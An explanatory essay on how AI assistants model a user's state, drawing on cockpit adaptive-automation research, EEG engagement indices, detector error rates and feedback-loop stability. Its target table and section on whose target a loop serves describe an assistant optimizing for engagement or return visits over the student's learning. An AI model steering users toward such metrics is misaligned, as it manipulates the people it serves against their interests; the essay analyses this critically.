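# When AI assistants model a user's state, whose interests does the adaptation serve?

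## What does it mean for an assistant to model a user's state?

User modeling is the branch of computer science that studies how a program represents the person using it. That representation, the user model, can be a line of stored text, a number computed from sensor data or a pattern inside a neural network. The program uses it to adapt to the person, for instance by explaining a term to a beginner but not to an expert. Designers traditionally built one model of a typical user. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, argued that people often differ too much for this to work, and that in such cases a system needs models of individual users.

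AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. People who type to an assistant unintentionally reveal what they know, what they want and often how they feel. The assistant can adapt its answers to this information, which is called personalization. Some of the information is lasting, such as the user's age. The rest is user state, a temporary condition such as mood, workload, confusion or current intention.

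Since the 1990s, engineers have studied a similar arrangement in cockpits called adaptive automation, in which the machine itself changes how much of a task it does according to the operator's state, the operator's performance or events. When a pilot has too much to do, the machine takes over a low-priority job and hands it back once the load eases. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, compare a good system to a skilled human assistant who helps without being asked. Their example of a bad system is one that shows non-essential weather updates to a pilot whose engine has failed and who needs to know where to land.

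### The closed loop, step by step

Adaptive automation that responds to the operator's state runs as a closed loop, in which the system measures a person, acts on the measurement, and then measures the effect of its action. Fairclough's *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis* sets out the stages of this loop for computers that read signals from the brain and body. The same stages apply to conversation with little change. For example, a student who has been working through mathematics with an assistant might write, "I give up on this proof."

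The signal is whatever the system can observe. In a cockpit, it might be heart rate or brain activity. Here, it is a six-word message and the messages before it, which might include three failed attempts at the same step.

The system uses the signal to estimate the user's state. Frustration is the obvious reading, but the student may have run out of time, got bored, or noticed that the theorem is false as stated. Fairclough stresses that any such estimate reduces a person's experience to a sparse pattern of data, and wants designers to teach users how fallible such estimates are.

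The system then compares the user's state with a target, the user state or outcome that the loop is built to produce or maintain. Knowing that a student is frustrated doesn't determine how the system should respond until somebody has chosen that target. The adaptation is the system's attempt to close the gap between the current state and the target. Fairclough also uses the example of frustration, which a system could respond to by offering help, suggesting a rest break or switching to a calming playlist.

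The adaptation has some effect on the student, and the system measures the student's state again from their next message. If the frustration has not gone down, the system can try something else. Over many rounds, it can also score each kind of response by how well it worked on this person, which Fairclough calls second-order adaptation. The system gradually learns which responses change the person's state, in either direction.

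The target does most of the work in the example. With the same signal and the same estimate, four different targets give four different replies:

| Target | Adaptation | What registers as success next time |
|---|---|---|
| The student can finish the proof alone | A hint: try the case n = 2 and see where the argument breaks | A correct next step |
| The student feels less frustrated | Comfort: this proof defeats many people, take a break | A calmer message |
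| The student has a finished proof | The full solution | No further questions about it |
| The student stays in the conversation | A prompt to keep chatting, perhaps about something easier | Another message, whatever it contains |

A single reply seldom shows which target the assistant is pursuing. A well-judged hint may also calm the student and keep them talking, so the first, second and fourth rows can look alike when a session goes well. The differences appear over weeks, because a student who returns every night and still cannot do induction fully meets the fourth target.

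Changing the adaptation takes very little engineering. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) describes a high-school tutor in which one language model works under 20 sets of written teaching instructions, and a second model chooses among them. The "Socratic" version must never reveal the direct answer. The "Coach" version is warm and opens every response with a short piece of praise, while the "Minimal" version keeps to two or three sentences. Our student would get rather different tutoring from each version, even if nothing about the student changed.

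An ordinary chatbot has no separate part for each stage of the loop. A single network reads the conversation and produces the reply, and its target is implicit in its training and instructions. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) builds the stages explicitly. Its system estimates the user's state at each turn $t$ and models how that state changes as $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, the probability of each possible state now, given the user's state a turn ago and what the system did then. The system uses this model to forecast how its next reply will affect the user and chooses the reply accordingly. This is closed-loop control in the full engineering sense, applied to a person.

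### What goes into a user model

Psychologists distinguish states, which are temporary, from traits, which last. Being frustrated with a particular proof is a state, while being anxious about mathematics is a trait. The words a person types depend heavily on the situation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) measured the same users in several contexts and found that 72–74% of the variation in its dataset of 5,001 psychological profiles lay within individuals rather than between them. Those figures may not hold for other datasets, but they suggest that an assistant that has learned only a user's traits misses much of what matters in a given conversation.

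Mistaking a temporary state for a lasting difficulty, or the reverse, harms the user. An assistant that records "struggles with proofs" after one bad night may give the user easier material for months. If it mistakes a lasting difficulty for a passing mood, it will keep encouraging someone who needs to go back a chapter.

A second distinction concerns where the information came from. Borgman and Plute's *User Models for Information Systems* sorts user models into stated and inferred ones. If the student writes "I'm frustrated, just give me hints," the information is stated. If the assistant concludes the same from "I give up," the information is inferred. People can misreport themselves, but they know what they have told the assistant. The student may not know that the assistant has inferred anything, in which case they can't correct a mistaken inference.

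### Where a language model can hold one

The simplest place is the context, the text the model reads before each reply. It includes the conversation so far, any instructions from the company running the service, and anything else the software inserts. The student's six words stay there and can influence every later answer in that chat, even if nobody writes "the user is frustrated" anywhere.

Stored memory is text or other data that the service keeps between chats and puts back into the context later. ChatGPT has had two kinds. According to OpenAI's help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, saved memories hold details that the user explicitly asked it to remember, while another setting lets it draw on past chats, so a passing remark about liking Thai food may influence a later lunch suggestion. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that builds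 a memory from many conversations without being asked. Users can read and correct a summary of the result. Memories can go out of date, and those about moods do so much faster than those about trips. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions being in Singapore, flies home, and keeps getting suggestions for Singapore restaurants.

The third place is the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. To read them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu, DePodesta and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people a chatbot's running estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage, and let them change those estimates.

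There is now some doubt about how much such probes reveal about the network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of the same conversations, without the network's activations, and it identified the four attributes with 92–98% accuracy. The probes that Chen and colleagues used to read the user model had scored 94–98%. Other language models had written those conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording itself largely indicated the attribute. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish an internal user model nor rule one out.

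Those four attributes are also lasting or slow to change. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on passing emotion in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one set of activation patterns for the emotion of whoever is speaking at that point in a dialogue and a nearly unrelated set for the emotion of the other party. The same patterns appeared when they relabeled the human and the assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2," so the patterns are not specific to users.

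The model's representations of emotion are also local, following the emotion relevant to the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that tracks a speaker's mood throughout a conversation. Their probe did well on test dialogues, but in ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers think the model may instead retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. If so, the model probably doesn't keep a running measure of user frustration, even where it responds to frustration quite reliably.

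### Who changes the settings

Cockpit researchers distinguish adaptive from adaptable systems by who initiates the change. Feigh and colleagues call a system adaptable if its adaptations are under human control and adaptive if they are not. *What to Automate* (2013) describes an aircraft autopilot as adaptable because the pilot can adjust the level of automation at any time.

*Personalizing LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (Richards, 2026) applies the same two terms to language models. An adaptive assistant infers what programmers need from how they interact with it, while an adaptable one lets them configure it. Adaptive assistants save effort but may profile people based on assumptions, whereas adaptable ones are more transparent but take more work to use. For the student, an adaptable tutor might have a "hints only" switch. But Feigh and colleagues note that changes initiated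 by the operator take time and attention, and a student who has just given up on a proof is unlikely to open a settings page. It would be better to set the switch earlier in the evening, but the student would then have to predict how they will feel later.

Real products both infer the user's state and let the user set it. For example, Chen and colleagues' dashboard infers the user's gender and then lets the user fix it at a different value.

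### Whose target it is

Several parties may benefit from the loop, and they don't all want the same row of the table.

The user may want relief in the moment, which the full solution provides, but later, with an exam in May, wish the assistant had given only a hint. Reflective goals, the aims a person would endorse after informed consideration, deserve weight, but the assistant has to estimate them too. A student who has decided to drop the course and just needs to hand in the homework may still want the full solution after careful thought.

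The developer, the company that trains the model, has an interest in revenue, reputation and returning users. The business deploying the assistant may be a separate firm, such as a tutoring company that sells to schools and reports minutes of use to them. Third parties also have a stake, including the teacher who marks the proof, classmates whose work the teacher compares with it, and the parents who pay. Fairclough listed similar parties for workplace systems, from the user's line manager and family to the designer and the supplying corporation. He warned that a loop built to raise productivity could "enfranchise the board of directors whilst enslaving their employees."

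Companies have begun to write rules about this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, ranks instructions from OpenAI first, from the business building on its models (the "developer") second, and from the user third. It says models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and that, in OpenAI's own consumer products, personalization should never override any principle ranked above a guideline. Fairclough uses "agenda" more broadly, calling every closed loop a "machine with an agenda" because it cannot run without a target. In this sense, an assistant that adapts to its user always has an agenda, and the question is whose agenda it is. Philosophers disagree about whether pursuing it amounts to manipulation.

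### How far the cockpit comparison goes

In both cases, the system must infer the user's state from signals that fit more than one explanation, and it acts on a person whose response becomes its next input. *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, a paper from NASA and the French aerospace institute ISAE by Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, describes a cockpit loop that compares the desired level of engagement with the level achieved and chooses a strategy based on the difference. The description also fits a tutor if "frustration" replaces "engagement". *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes combining the two lines of work in a study that would adapt a language model's responses to data from an eye tracker and a headset that records brain activity.

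Both also involve delay. An assistant may get no new measurement until the student writes again, and the evidence of whether the student learned any induction may come in an exam that the assistant will never see. The mathematics of feedback shows that late measurements can make a loop overcorrect.

Conversation has one advantage over classifying a pilot's brain activity by computer, because the user can dispute the assistant's reading of their state. The student can write, "I'm not upset, I just think the theorem is wrong."

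The comparison is much weaker on what counts as success. Stephens and colleagues advise designers to target mental states that predict human performance and that instruments can identify robustly. This is sensible advice when everyone agrees what performance is. The desired level of engagement may vary with the phase of flight, and they concede that "mental workload," the field's traditional quantity, remains ill-defined. But pilot, airline and passengers all want the aircraft to land safely, and they can judge the loop by that standard.

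Some conversations offer a comparable test, such as whether the repaired code runs, but many don't. There is no agreed outcome for scoring a reply to someone talking through a breakup, and even tutoring is hard to measure. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) introduces an index of how well an AI tutor fits its teaching to a situation. The index scores the options the tutor selects for a written case, such as how complex to make the content. The paper finds that optimizing a pedagogical metric can make the tutoring worse. Without an agreed measure, a developer who wants a closed loop has to choose a substitute, and the most readily available are ratings, return visits and conversation length, which chat services already record.

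## How well could earlier machines read an operator's state, and did adapting to it help?

Researchers working on cockpits and military control stations could test whether reading an operator's state was worthwhile, because they broadly agreed on what good performance was. Two of the programs that tried it, one at NASA and one at the engineering company Honeywell, both relied partly on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

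### The engagement index

An EEG trace mixes rhythms of different speeds, and software can measure how much power lies in each band of frequencies. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, used three bands: theta (4–8 cycles per second), alpha (8–13) and beta (13–22). They combined the three into an engagement index:

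$$E = \frac{20 \times \text{beta}}{\text{alpha} + \text{theta}}$$

The 20 only scales the result. When people become absorbed in a task, beta tends to make up more of the signal while alpha and theta weaken, so the index rises. For example, using invented values, a beta power of 10, an alpha of 12 and a theta of 8 give an index of 10. If alpha falls to 8 and the other two stay the same, the index rises to 12.5.

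Researchers are a little loose about what the index measures. Prinzel and colleagues describe it as an index of engagement or arousal, but also treat a rise as a sign of greater mental workload. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues used it in Honeywell's system. In *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (2004), they call it a measure of alertness and, a few lines later, of focused attention. Alertness and focused attention are different, since a person can be wide awake and attending to nothing in particular.

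NASA researchers chose the index by trying several ratios of EEG bands in a working loop and keeping the one that behaved most differently when they reversed the direction of the loop's response. This is a sensible way to choose a control signal. It shows that the index changes when a task passes between person and machine, but not that the index measures engagement.

In the NASA system, a computer recalculated the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of EEG. It compared the result with the person's baseline, recorded while they sat quietly before the experiment. The machine took over a tracking task when the index was above baseline and handed it back when the index was below. The target was therefore a moderate level of engagement, defined separately for each person. An earlier version had compared each reading only with the one before it, so it could take work away from an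 operator who was far less engaged than usual merely because the index had risen slightly.

### One signal can fit several states

Many things can change a bodily signal. *Fundamentals of physiological computing* (Fairclough, 2008) describes four possible relationships between bodily measures and mental states, following earlier work by the psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues.

| Mapping | What it means | Example |
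|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One measure tracks one state and nothing else | Very rare, especially once researchers test it outside the laboratory |
| Many-to-one | Several measures together indicate one state | Mental effort, from frontal brain activity, blood pressure and variation in heart rate |
| One-to-many | One measure responds to several states | Blood pressure, which rises with excitement, frustration or stress |
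| Many-to-many | Several measures respond to several states | Effort and stress, which both affect blood pressure and variation in heart rate |

Designers want the relationship in the first row but usually get one of the last two. Fairclough imagines a tutoring program that reads a learner's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), treats a rise as frustration and offers help. Blood pressure rises with frustration, but it also rises when people enjoy a challenge, so the program will sometimes interrupt a student who is enjoying a proof and give away the step they were about to find. Adding a second sensor helps only if it responds differently to frustration and enjoyment.

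A designer can also lose information by reducing a person's state to one number. Fairclough suggests plotting engagement against distress. Someone with low engagement and high distress is overloaded and has started to give up, and probably needs less to do, while someone equally disengaged but not distressed is bored and may need more. Both could have the same engagement index. NASA's loop returned work to the operator whenever the index dropped, which suits the bored operator but might be the worst response to the overloaded one.

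To check any of these inferences, researchers need to know what state the person was really in, which no instrument can measure. Some instead try to induce a particular state by showing people upsetting pictures, setting hard puzzles, or delaying the response of the computer mouse. Researchers can also ask people how they feel. Fairclough considers this the best available approximation to private experience, even though asking during a task interrupts it and asking afterwards relies on unreliable memory.

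Fairclough points out that a classifier said to "detect frustration" has learned to tell one experimental condition from another. Frustration with a mathematics test may produce quite different physical responses from frustration with a slow mouse. Garg makes a similar objection to the probes that read user models from chatbots.

### How a 90% accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

In their literature review, Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Humphrey and Kramer distinguished two levels of workload 90% of the time, using between 1 and 11 seconds of brain responses. But the review also describes two research teams that failed to reproduce their own earlier findings about brain responses and workload.

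Even dependable 90% accuracy means less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators are overloaded 5% of the time. A detector raises an alarm in 90% of the readings taken when they are overloaded (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the readings taken when they are not (its specificity).

Out of 1,000 readings, 50 come from an overloaded operator, and the detector catches 45 of them. The other 950 come from an operator who is coping, and the detector wrongly raises an alarm on 95. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are right:

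$$P(\text{overload} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

So about two alarms in three are false. In an experiment that kept people overloaded half the time, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Experimenters use such designs because they need enough examples of each state, but the resulting figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. A loop that took a reading every two seconds, as NASA's did, would take 1,800 an hour. With the invented detector, 171 of those would be false alarms, although many would come in clumps because each reading shares most of its data with the previous one.

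Designers can trade one kind of error for the other, as Honeywell's team did in the second version of its system. *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) describes the system's three gauges of workload: the engagement index, a measure of arousal from the heartbeat, and a measure of stress that combined the heartbeat with pupil size, sweating and muscle tension. The system treated workload as high if any gauge was high.

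If three gauges each had the 90% figures above and erred independently, an alarm triggered by any one of them would catch 99.9% of overloads. It would also go off in 27% of the readings from operators who were coping, and only 16% of alarms would be right. If the alarm required all three gauges to detect an overload, 97% of alarms would be right, but 27% of overloads would be missed. Real gauges don't err independently (two of Honeywell's used the heart), so combining them has smaller effects than in this example.

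Which error matters more depends on what the system does after an alarm. Data from Honeywell's first trial allow a rough calculation. The system's communications scheduler was software that decided how and when to deliver radio messages to a soldier. After delivering a message, it used two further gauges of brain activity to judge whether the soldier had taken it in, and repeated the message if it seemed they hadn't.

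Participants acknowledged 72.5% of messages the first time. The scheduler repeated 71.6% of the messages they missed and 23.7% of the messages they had acknowledged, so about 53% of the repeats followed a missed message. If people had missed only 5% of messages and the scheduler had been just as accurate, that share would have been about 14%.

Dorneich and colleagues note that some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct, because a busy soldier can say "acknowledge" without understanding anything. Even a needless repeat takes only a few seconds, and hearing an order twice is much better than missing it. A tutor that reveals the full solution on a false alarm does more harm, because the student can't go back to not knowing it.

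### Did the help work because of its timing?

In that first trial, 12 men played a platoon leader in a video game. They had to reach an objective, shoot enemies but not their own side, and handle radio messages. Each man played with the scheduler on and with it off. When workload was high, the men knew more of what the messages had said and hit enemies more successfully with the scheduler on. It didn't significantly raise the share of messages they answered correctly, and they took longer to reach the objective, partly because they sometimes stopped to listen when they heard a warning tone.

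The second trial, with 14 men, produced much larger effects. With the scheduler on, correct responses to messages rose from 57 to 114 out of 143, and correct answers to questions about the situation rose from 22 to 49 out of 84. The average run took 965 seconds instead of 469 because more of the men heard and obeyed orders to hold their position, as the researchers had expected. Workload ratings did not change significantly.

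The numbers are impressive, but both trials compared help with no help. A soldier who hears important messages twice will probably understand more of them, whatever triggers the repeat. We could credit the brain and heart sensors only if a trial showed that the same amount of help works less well at other times.

Other parts of the second trial strengthen this doubt. In one scenario, the men had to arrange a medical evacuation while finding their way out of an unfamiliar area. When workload was high, the system filled in much of the casualty report for them, and their correct answers rose from 50 out of 98 to all 98. A belt of vibrating motors also guided them along a safe route, and they walked into 5 ambushes instead of 19. Once triggered, the belt stayed on until they reached safety, because switching it off halfway would have left them lost. The sensors could therefore affect only when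 this help began.

In another scenario, the men searched surveillance photographs for enemy soldiers. The designers expected attention to flag over a long stretch with few targets, and the system would then draw yellow boxes around likely ones. But the men without help were as accurate at the end (66.2%) as participants had been at the start (65.8%), so there was no decline for well-timed help to correct. The men who got the boxes still reached 85%, although the automatic target finder was right only 68% of the time on its own. The improvement seems to come from having a second check on the photographs, and it might have been just as large with the boxes on throughout. Dorneich and colleagues argue that their aids could do harm if left on all the time, but the trial had no always-on group to test this.

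Other research studied people controlling simulated uncrewed combat aircraft. Fairclough describes a system by Glenn Wilson's group in which a neural network classified the operator's level of mental workload from EEG and measures such as heart and breathing rate. The system automated parts of the task when the operator was overloaded. Russell (2005), in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, a dissertation that Wilson sponsored, reports that aiding the operator in this way increased mission effectiveness by 67%. That is a large gain in a fairly realistic task, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how much of it came from timing the aid to the operator's workload.

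Prinzel and colleagues designed their 2001 trial around the problem that switching a task between person and machine may help people regardless of their state. An earlier experiment, in which 48 students did either one task or several at once, had found that a loop driven by a person's own EEG could moderate their engagement, but such a loop also keeps switching the task. In one of the studies that Prinzel and colleagues review, six pilots tracked a target better when the automation switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60, on a fixed schedule that ignored their state.

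The trial had 36 participants, in three groups of 12. Everyone used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered on a cross while counting occasional high-pitched tones. In the adaptive group, each person's own engagement index determined when the machine took over the joystick task. Each member of the second group was "yoked" to someone in the first and got that person's exact sequence of changes in control, regardless of their own brain activity. The third group got a matching number of changes at random times.

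| Group | What set the timing | Tracking error | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | The person's own index | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | Another person's index | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | Chance | 10.45 | 88.5 |

Lower is better in both columns. The averages include a session in which the researchers reversed the loop's response, so they probably understate the benefit of the ordinary version. The adaptive group's performance in the ordinary session was the best of any group in either session.

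The researchers also measured the P300, a brain response to rare sounds that shrinks when people are busy with something else. In the ordinary session, it was about twice as large in the adaptive group as in the other two, which suggests that those participants had more attention to spare. This result is harder to dismiss because the loop didn't use the P300, so it wasn't directly optimizing that measure.

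This is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence that people should have such a system, because no group in the trial did the task entirely by hand or left it entirely to the machine. The yoked and random groups lost and regained the joystick at moments that may have been bad for them, so some of the gap could be harm to them rather than benefit to the adaptive group. In the ordinary session, control also switched between person and machine about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. Students moving a circle around a screen can put up with that, but it is hard to imagine a pilot doing so on a landing approach.

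### When adapting made things worse

The type of help matters as well as its timing. Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, asked people to control a simulated ground robot while they watched for threats and looked for changes on a map. Taylor designed the task to strain mainly vision. One aid beeped to support the search, and another took over the driving. The amount of automation stayed fixed in some runs and rose and fell with the difficulty of the task in others.

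Making either aid adaptive lowered the operators' performance. Adapting the driving aid also raised their workload, while adapting the beeping aid to difficulty reduced it.

Faulty sensors can't explain these results, because the automation followed the difficulty of the task, which the experimenter controlled, rather than a guess from brain waves. One likely problem is that the driving aid relieved operators of physical work when they were short of visual attention. A tutor could make the same sort of mistake by correctly noticing that a student is struggling and switching to shorter, simpler sentences, when the student lacks the definition of a prime number. Taylor also found that automated driving seemed to disengage people from the task, much as a long, dull watch does.

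The benefit of adaptation may also depend on a person's workload. Dorneich and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation by Prinzel's group to adapt only at the extremes of engagement, and they found benefits mainly under high workload. If that is right, a system that keeps adjusting to moderate changes in state is adapting where it helps least.

### What the wider record adds

The meta-analysis *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) averages the results of 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Positive values mean better results with adaptive automation.

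| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust in the automation | 0.40 | Described only as wider |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. The gain is modest but useful, and the estimate for workload is larger. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) did not compute an average, but similarly found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance. It also generally improved operators' understanding of the automation and seemed to help them notice and recover from automation failures, though there was little research on this last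 effect.

Johnson's averages call for some caution. The comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, so the averages, like the results of Honeywell's trials, don't separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of the help itself. Johnson also included systems in which operators changed the level of automation themselves, so the averages don't cover only machines that read people. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies or give the statistics on how much their results varied, although Johnson promises those statistics in the methods section. An average of 0.35 could come from studies that nearly all found a small benefit, or from a mix of large benefits and harm like Taylor's.

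The paper's comparison of triggers bears most directly on user models. Johnson reports that systems triggered by the operator's state brought the strongest gains, followed by those triggered by events such as an emergency. Systems that stepped in when the operator's performance dropped did worst and were the least consistent. Johnson gives no separate effect sizes for the three, so the ranking is only suggestive.

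Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation triggered by poor performance sometimes left operators more tired and anxious than automation triggered by events or by the operators themselves. Johnson suggests a plausible reason, which is that operators may worry about the machine taking over whenever they falter. A student whose tutor simplifies everything after each wrong answer might well feel the same.

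There is almost no evidence on what people can still do once the help is gone, which is what matters for a student who has to sit an exam. None of the 35 studies measured whether operators kept their skills in the long term, though two had participants do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, perhaps because the machine had done the difficult parts.

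### Other people and other days

Fairclough wants designers to check that a bodily signal is reliable, meaning that it indicates the same state across people, across sessions, and both in the laboratory and in ordinary life. A signal that identifies engagement perfectly in one laboratory may do so only for the tasks used there.

The builders of these systems expected people to differ. Prinzel and colleagues compared each person with their own baseline. By Fairclough's account, Wilson and Russell went further. Before the experiment, they gave each participant versions of the task that ranged from simple to extremely difficult, asked how hard each version felt, and used the answers to set that person's easy, medium, hard and impossible levels. Honeywell's engineers thought that only some of the gauges might work on any given person, and they couldn't say in advance which ones, so they adopted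 their any-of-three rule, which caused extra false alarms.

Adjusting to the individual in this way probably made the systems work better, but it also limits how far their results apply to a new user, or to the same user on another day. Prinzel and colleagues recorded each baseline shortly before the trial began, so the trial can't show whether that baseline would still have been right a week later, after a bad night's sleep or three cups of coffee.

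A chatbot starts with a typed message from a stranger. It can't first record a ten-minute baseline of the user at rest, so a message that seems curt may just be how that person normally writes.

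## When does adapting to a person make the loop oscillate or run away?

A system can estimate its user's state accurately, have a sensible target and still make things worse by reacting too strongly or too late. Similarly, in a shower with a long pipe, you turn the tap because the water is cold, then turn it further when nothing happens. When the hot water from both turns arrives, you turn the tap back too far, and soon the water is cold again.

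Whether a loop oscillates or runs away depends on its delay, its gain (how strongly it reacts to a given gap between the measured state and the target), and the direction of its response. Negative feedback reduces that gap. Positive feedback amplifies a change in the user's state. Neither term implies that the effect is good or bad.

### What delay does

Let $e(t)$ be the gap between the user's state and the target at step $t$, where a step is one round of measuring and adapting. Suppose each adaptation corrects $K$ times the measured gap, so that $K$ is the gain. If the measurement is up to date, then

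$$e(t+1) = e(t) - K\,e(t) = (1-K)\,e(t)$$

With $K = 0.5$ the gap halves at every step, and with $K = 1$ it closes in one step. With $K$ above 1, every step overshoots the target, and the overshoot shrinks if $K$ is below 2 and grows if $K$ is above 2.

Now suppose the system acts on a reading that is one step old:

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - K\,e(t-1)$$

If $K = 1$ again and the gap has been 1 for two steps, it runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps repeating. When the gap reaches 0, the system should do nothing, but its latest reading is still 1, so it makes another full correction and pushes the person past the target.

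To find out which gains are safe, we can look for solutions of the form $e(t) = z^t$. Substituting gives $z^2 - z + K = 0$, so

$$z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4K}}{2}$$

Up to $K = 1/4$ the square root is real and the gap shrinks smoothly. Above 1/4 we are taking the root of a negative number, which makes $z$ complex and the gap oscillate. The size of $z$ is then $\sqrt{K}$, so the swings die away if $K$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Longer delays tighten both limits:

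| Age of the reading, in steps | Highest gain without oscillation | Gain above which the swings grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

A system that works from old readings therefore has to make small corrections, which makes it slow to adapt. With readings three steps old, it can adjust smoothly by correcting about a tenth of the measured gap at a time.

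The analysis so far assumes negative feedback. With positive feedback the sign flips, and the gap grows even with no delay, as $e(t+1) = (1+K)\,e(t)$. At $K = 0.2$ it grows by 20% a step and is about six times as large after ten steps. Lowering the gain only slows the growth. In practice the growth stops when the person's state reaches a limit, such as complete boredom, but the person may then be stuck there.

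These results are arithmetic and give no value of $K$ for any real person. They also assume that an adaptation has the same effect every time, which is doubtful for people.

### Simulated aircraft and real delays

Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker studied the same problem in *Human Transient Into-the-Loop Simulation for NGATS*, for an air traffic system the United States was planning. They simulated an aircraft responding to a new command, such as a change of heading. With a controller gain of 0.4 and no delay, the aircraft moved smoothly to its new setting. With ten times the gain, it overshot by an unacceptable amount.

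With the gain still at 0.4, adding a delay as long as the aircraft's own response lag caused a slight overshoot. When the controller checked the aircraft only once every five lag times and held the same input in between, the swings grew without limit.

When Sheridan and colleagues made every delay and lag ten times longer and the gain ten times smaller, the response had exactly the same shape but took ten times as long. So a delay is long or short only relative to the gain and to how quickly the controlled system responds. A three-second delay could be disastrous when correcting a fighter plane's pitch but irrelevant when choosing next week's homework.

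The loop can oscillate when a correction arrives so late that the swing has already reversed. The correction then pushes with the swing instead of against it, which turns negative feedback into positive feedback. In pilot-induced oscillation, for example, an inexperienced pilot's efforts to correct the aircraft's pitch help drive the oscillation.

Human delays also vary widely. Sheridan and colleagues show data from teams of nuclear operators recovering from a simulated sudden loss of coolant. The teams' recovery times were skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. A designer who plans for the average delay will sometimes meet a much longer one.

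People who control distant robots avoid this problem with a strategy Sheridan and colleagues call "move and wait." When a signal takes three seconds to travel to the moon and back, the operator makes a small movement, waits until its effect has settled, and only then looks and moves again. Sheridan and colleagues think this is also why today's air traffic control doesn't oscillate. A controller gives a pilot a heading and lets the aircraft reach it without continuously correcting the turn.

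### NASA's loop, run forwards and backwards

The NASA loop that used the EEG engagement index to control automation could only switch the joystick between the person and the machine, so it could not vary the size of its corrections. Like a household thermostat, an on-off loop keeps switching even when it works perfectly.

In a simple model, engagement rises steadily while the person steers and falls at the same rate while the machine steers, and the readings are $d$ seconds old. Control therefore switches $d$ seconds after engagement passes the target. Engagement takes another $d$ seconds to return to the target, then moves past it for $d$ seconds before the next switch, so control changes hands every $2d$ seconds. Halving the delay would double the number of switches and halve how far engagement strays from the target, so more frequent switching can accompany steadier engagement.

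Each reading in Prinzel and colleagues' 2001 trial was an average over 20 seconds, so the data were about 10 seconds old. The model predicts a switch every 20 seconds, and the real loop switched about every 14 seconds. Random variation in the EEG would add switches, so the model's prediction is at least roughly right.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, ran the test that led NASA to choose beta/(alpha + theta) as its engagement index. They compared how the loop behaved under negative and positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the machine took over the tracking task when the person's engagement rose and gave it back when engagement fell, so the researchers expected short, regular cycles. Under positive feedback, the person kept the joystick when engagement rose and lost it when engagement fell. The researchers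 expected this to reinforce whichever state the person was in, producing long, irregular spells in one mode.

Reversing the loop is a clever test, because it should make no systematic difference if steering has no effect on the index. But Pope and colleagues tested only six people and, as their successor Frederick Freeman pointed out, reported only the number of runs under each kind of feedback.

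Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 people, 12 for each of three indices. The computer updated the index every two seconds and responded to whether it was rising or falling. Each person did three 16-minute trials, in which the direction of the feedback switched every four minutes.

Negative feedback consistently produced more switches only with beta/(alpha + theta). With beta/alpha and 1/alpha, the pattern was inconsistent and, if anything, reversed. The difference persisted across all three trials, so practice and tiredness probably don't explain it.

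People also steered better under negative feedback, with an average tracking error about 8% lower (11.07 against 12.03). Error was measured only while people had the joystick, and technical problems with earlier participants limited the data to the last 18. The improvement did not differ significantly between the indices, although only one of them produced the expected switching. With six people per index, Freeman could easily have missed a real difference, but the result doesn't link better steering to the switching pattern.

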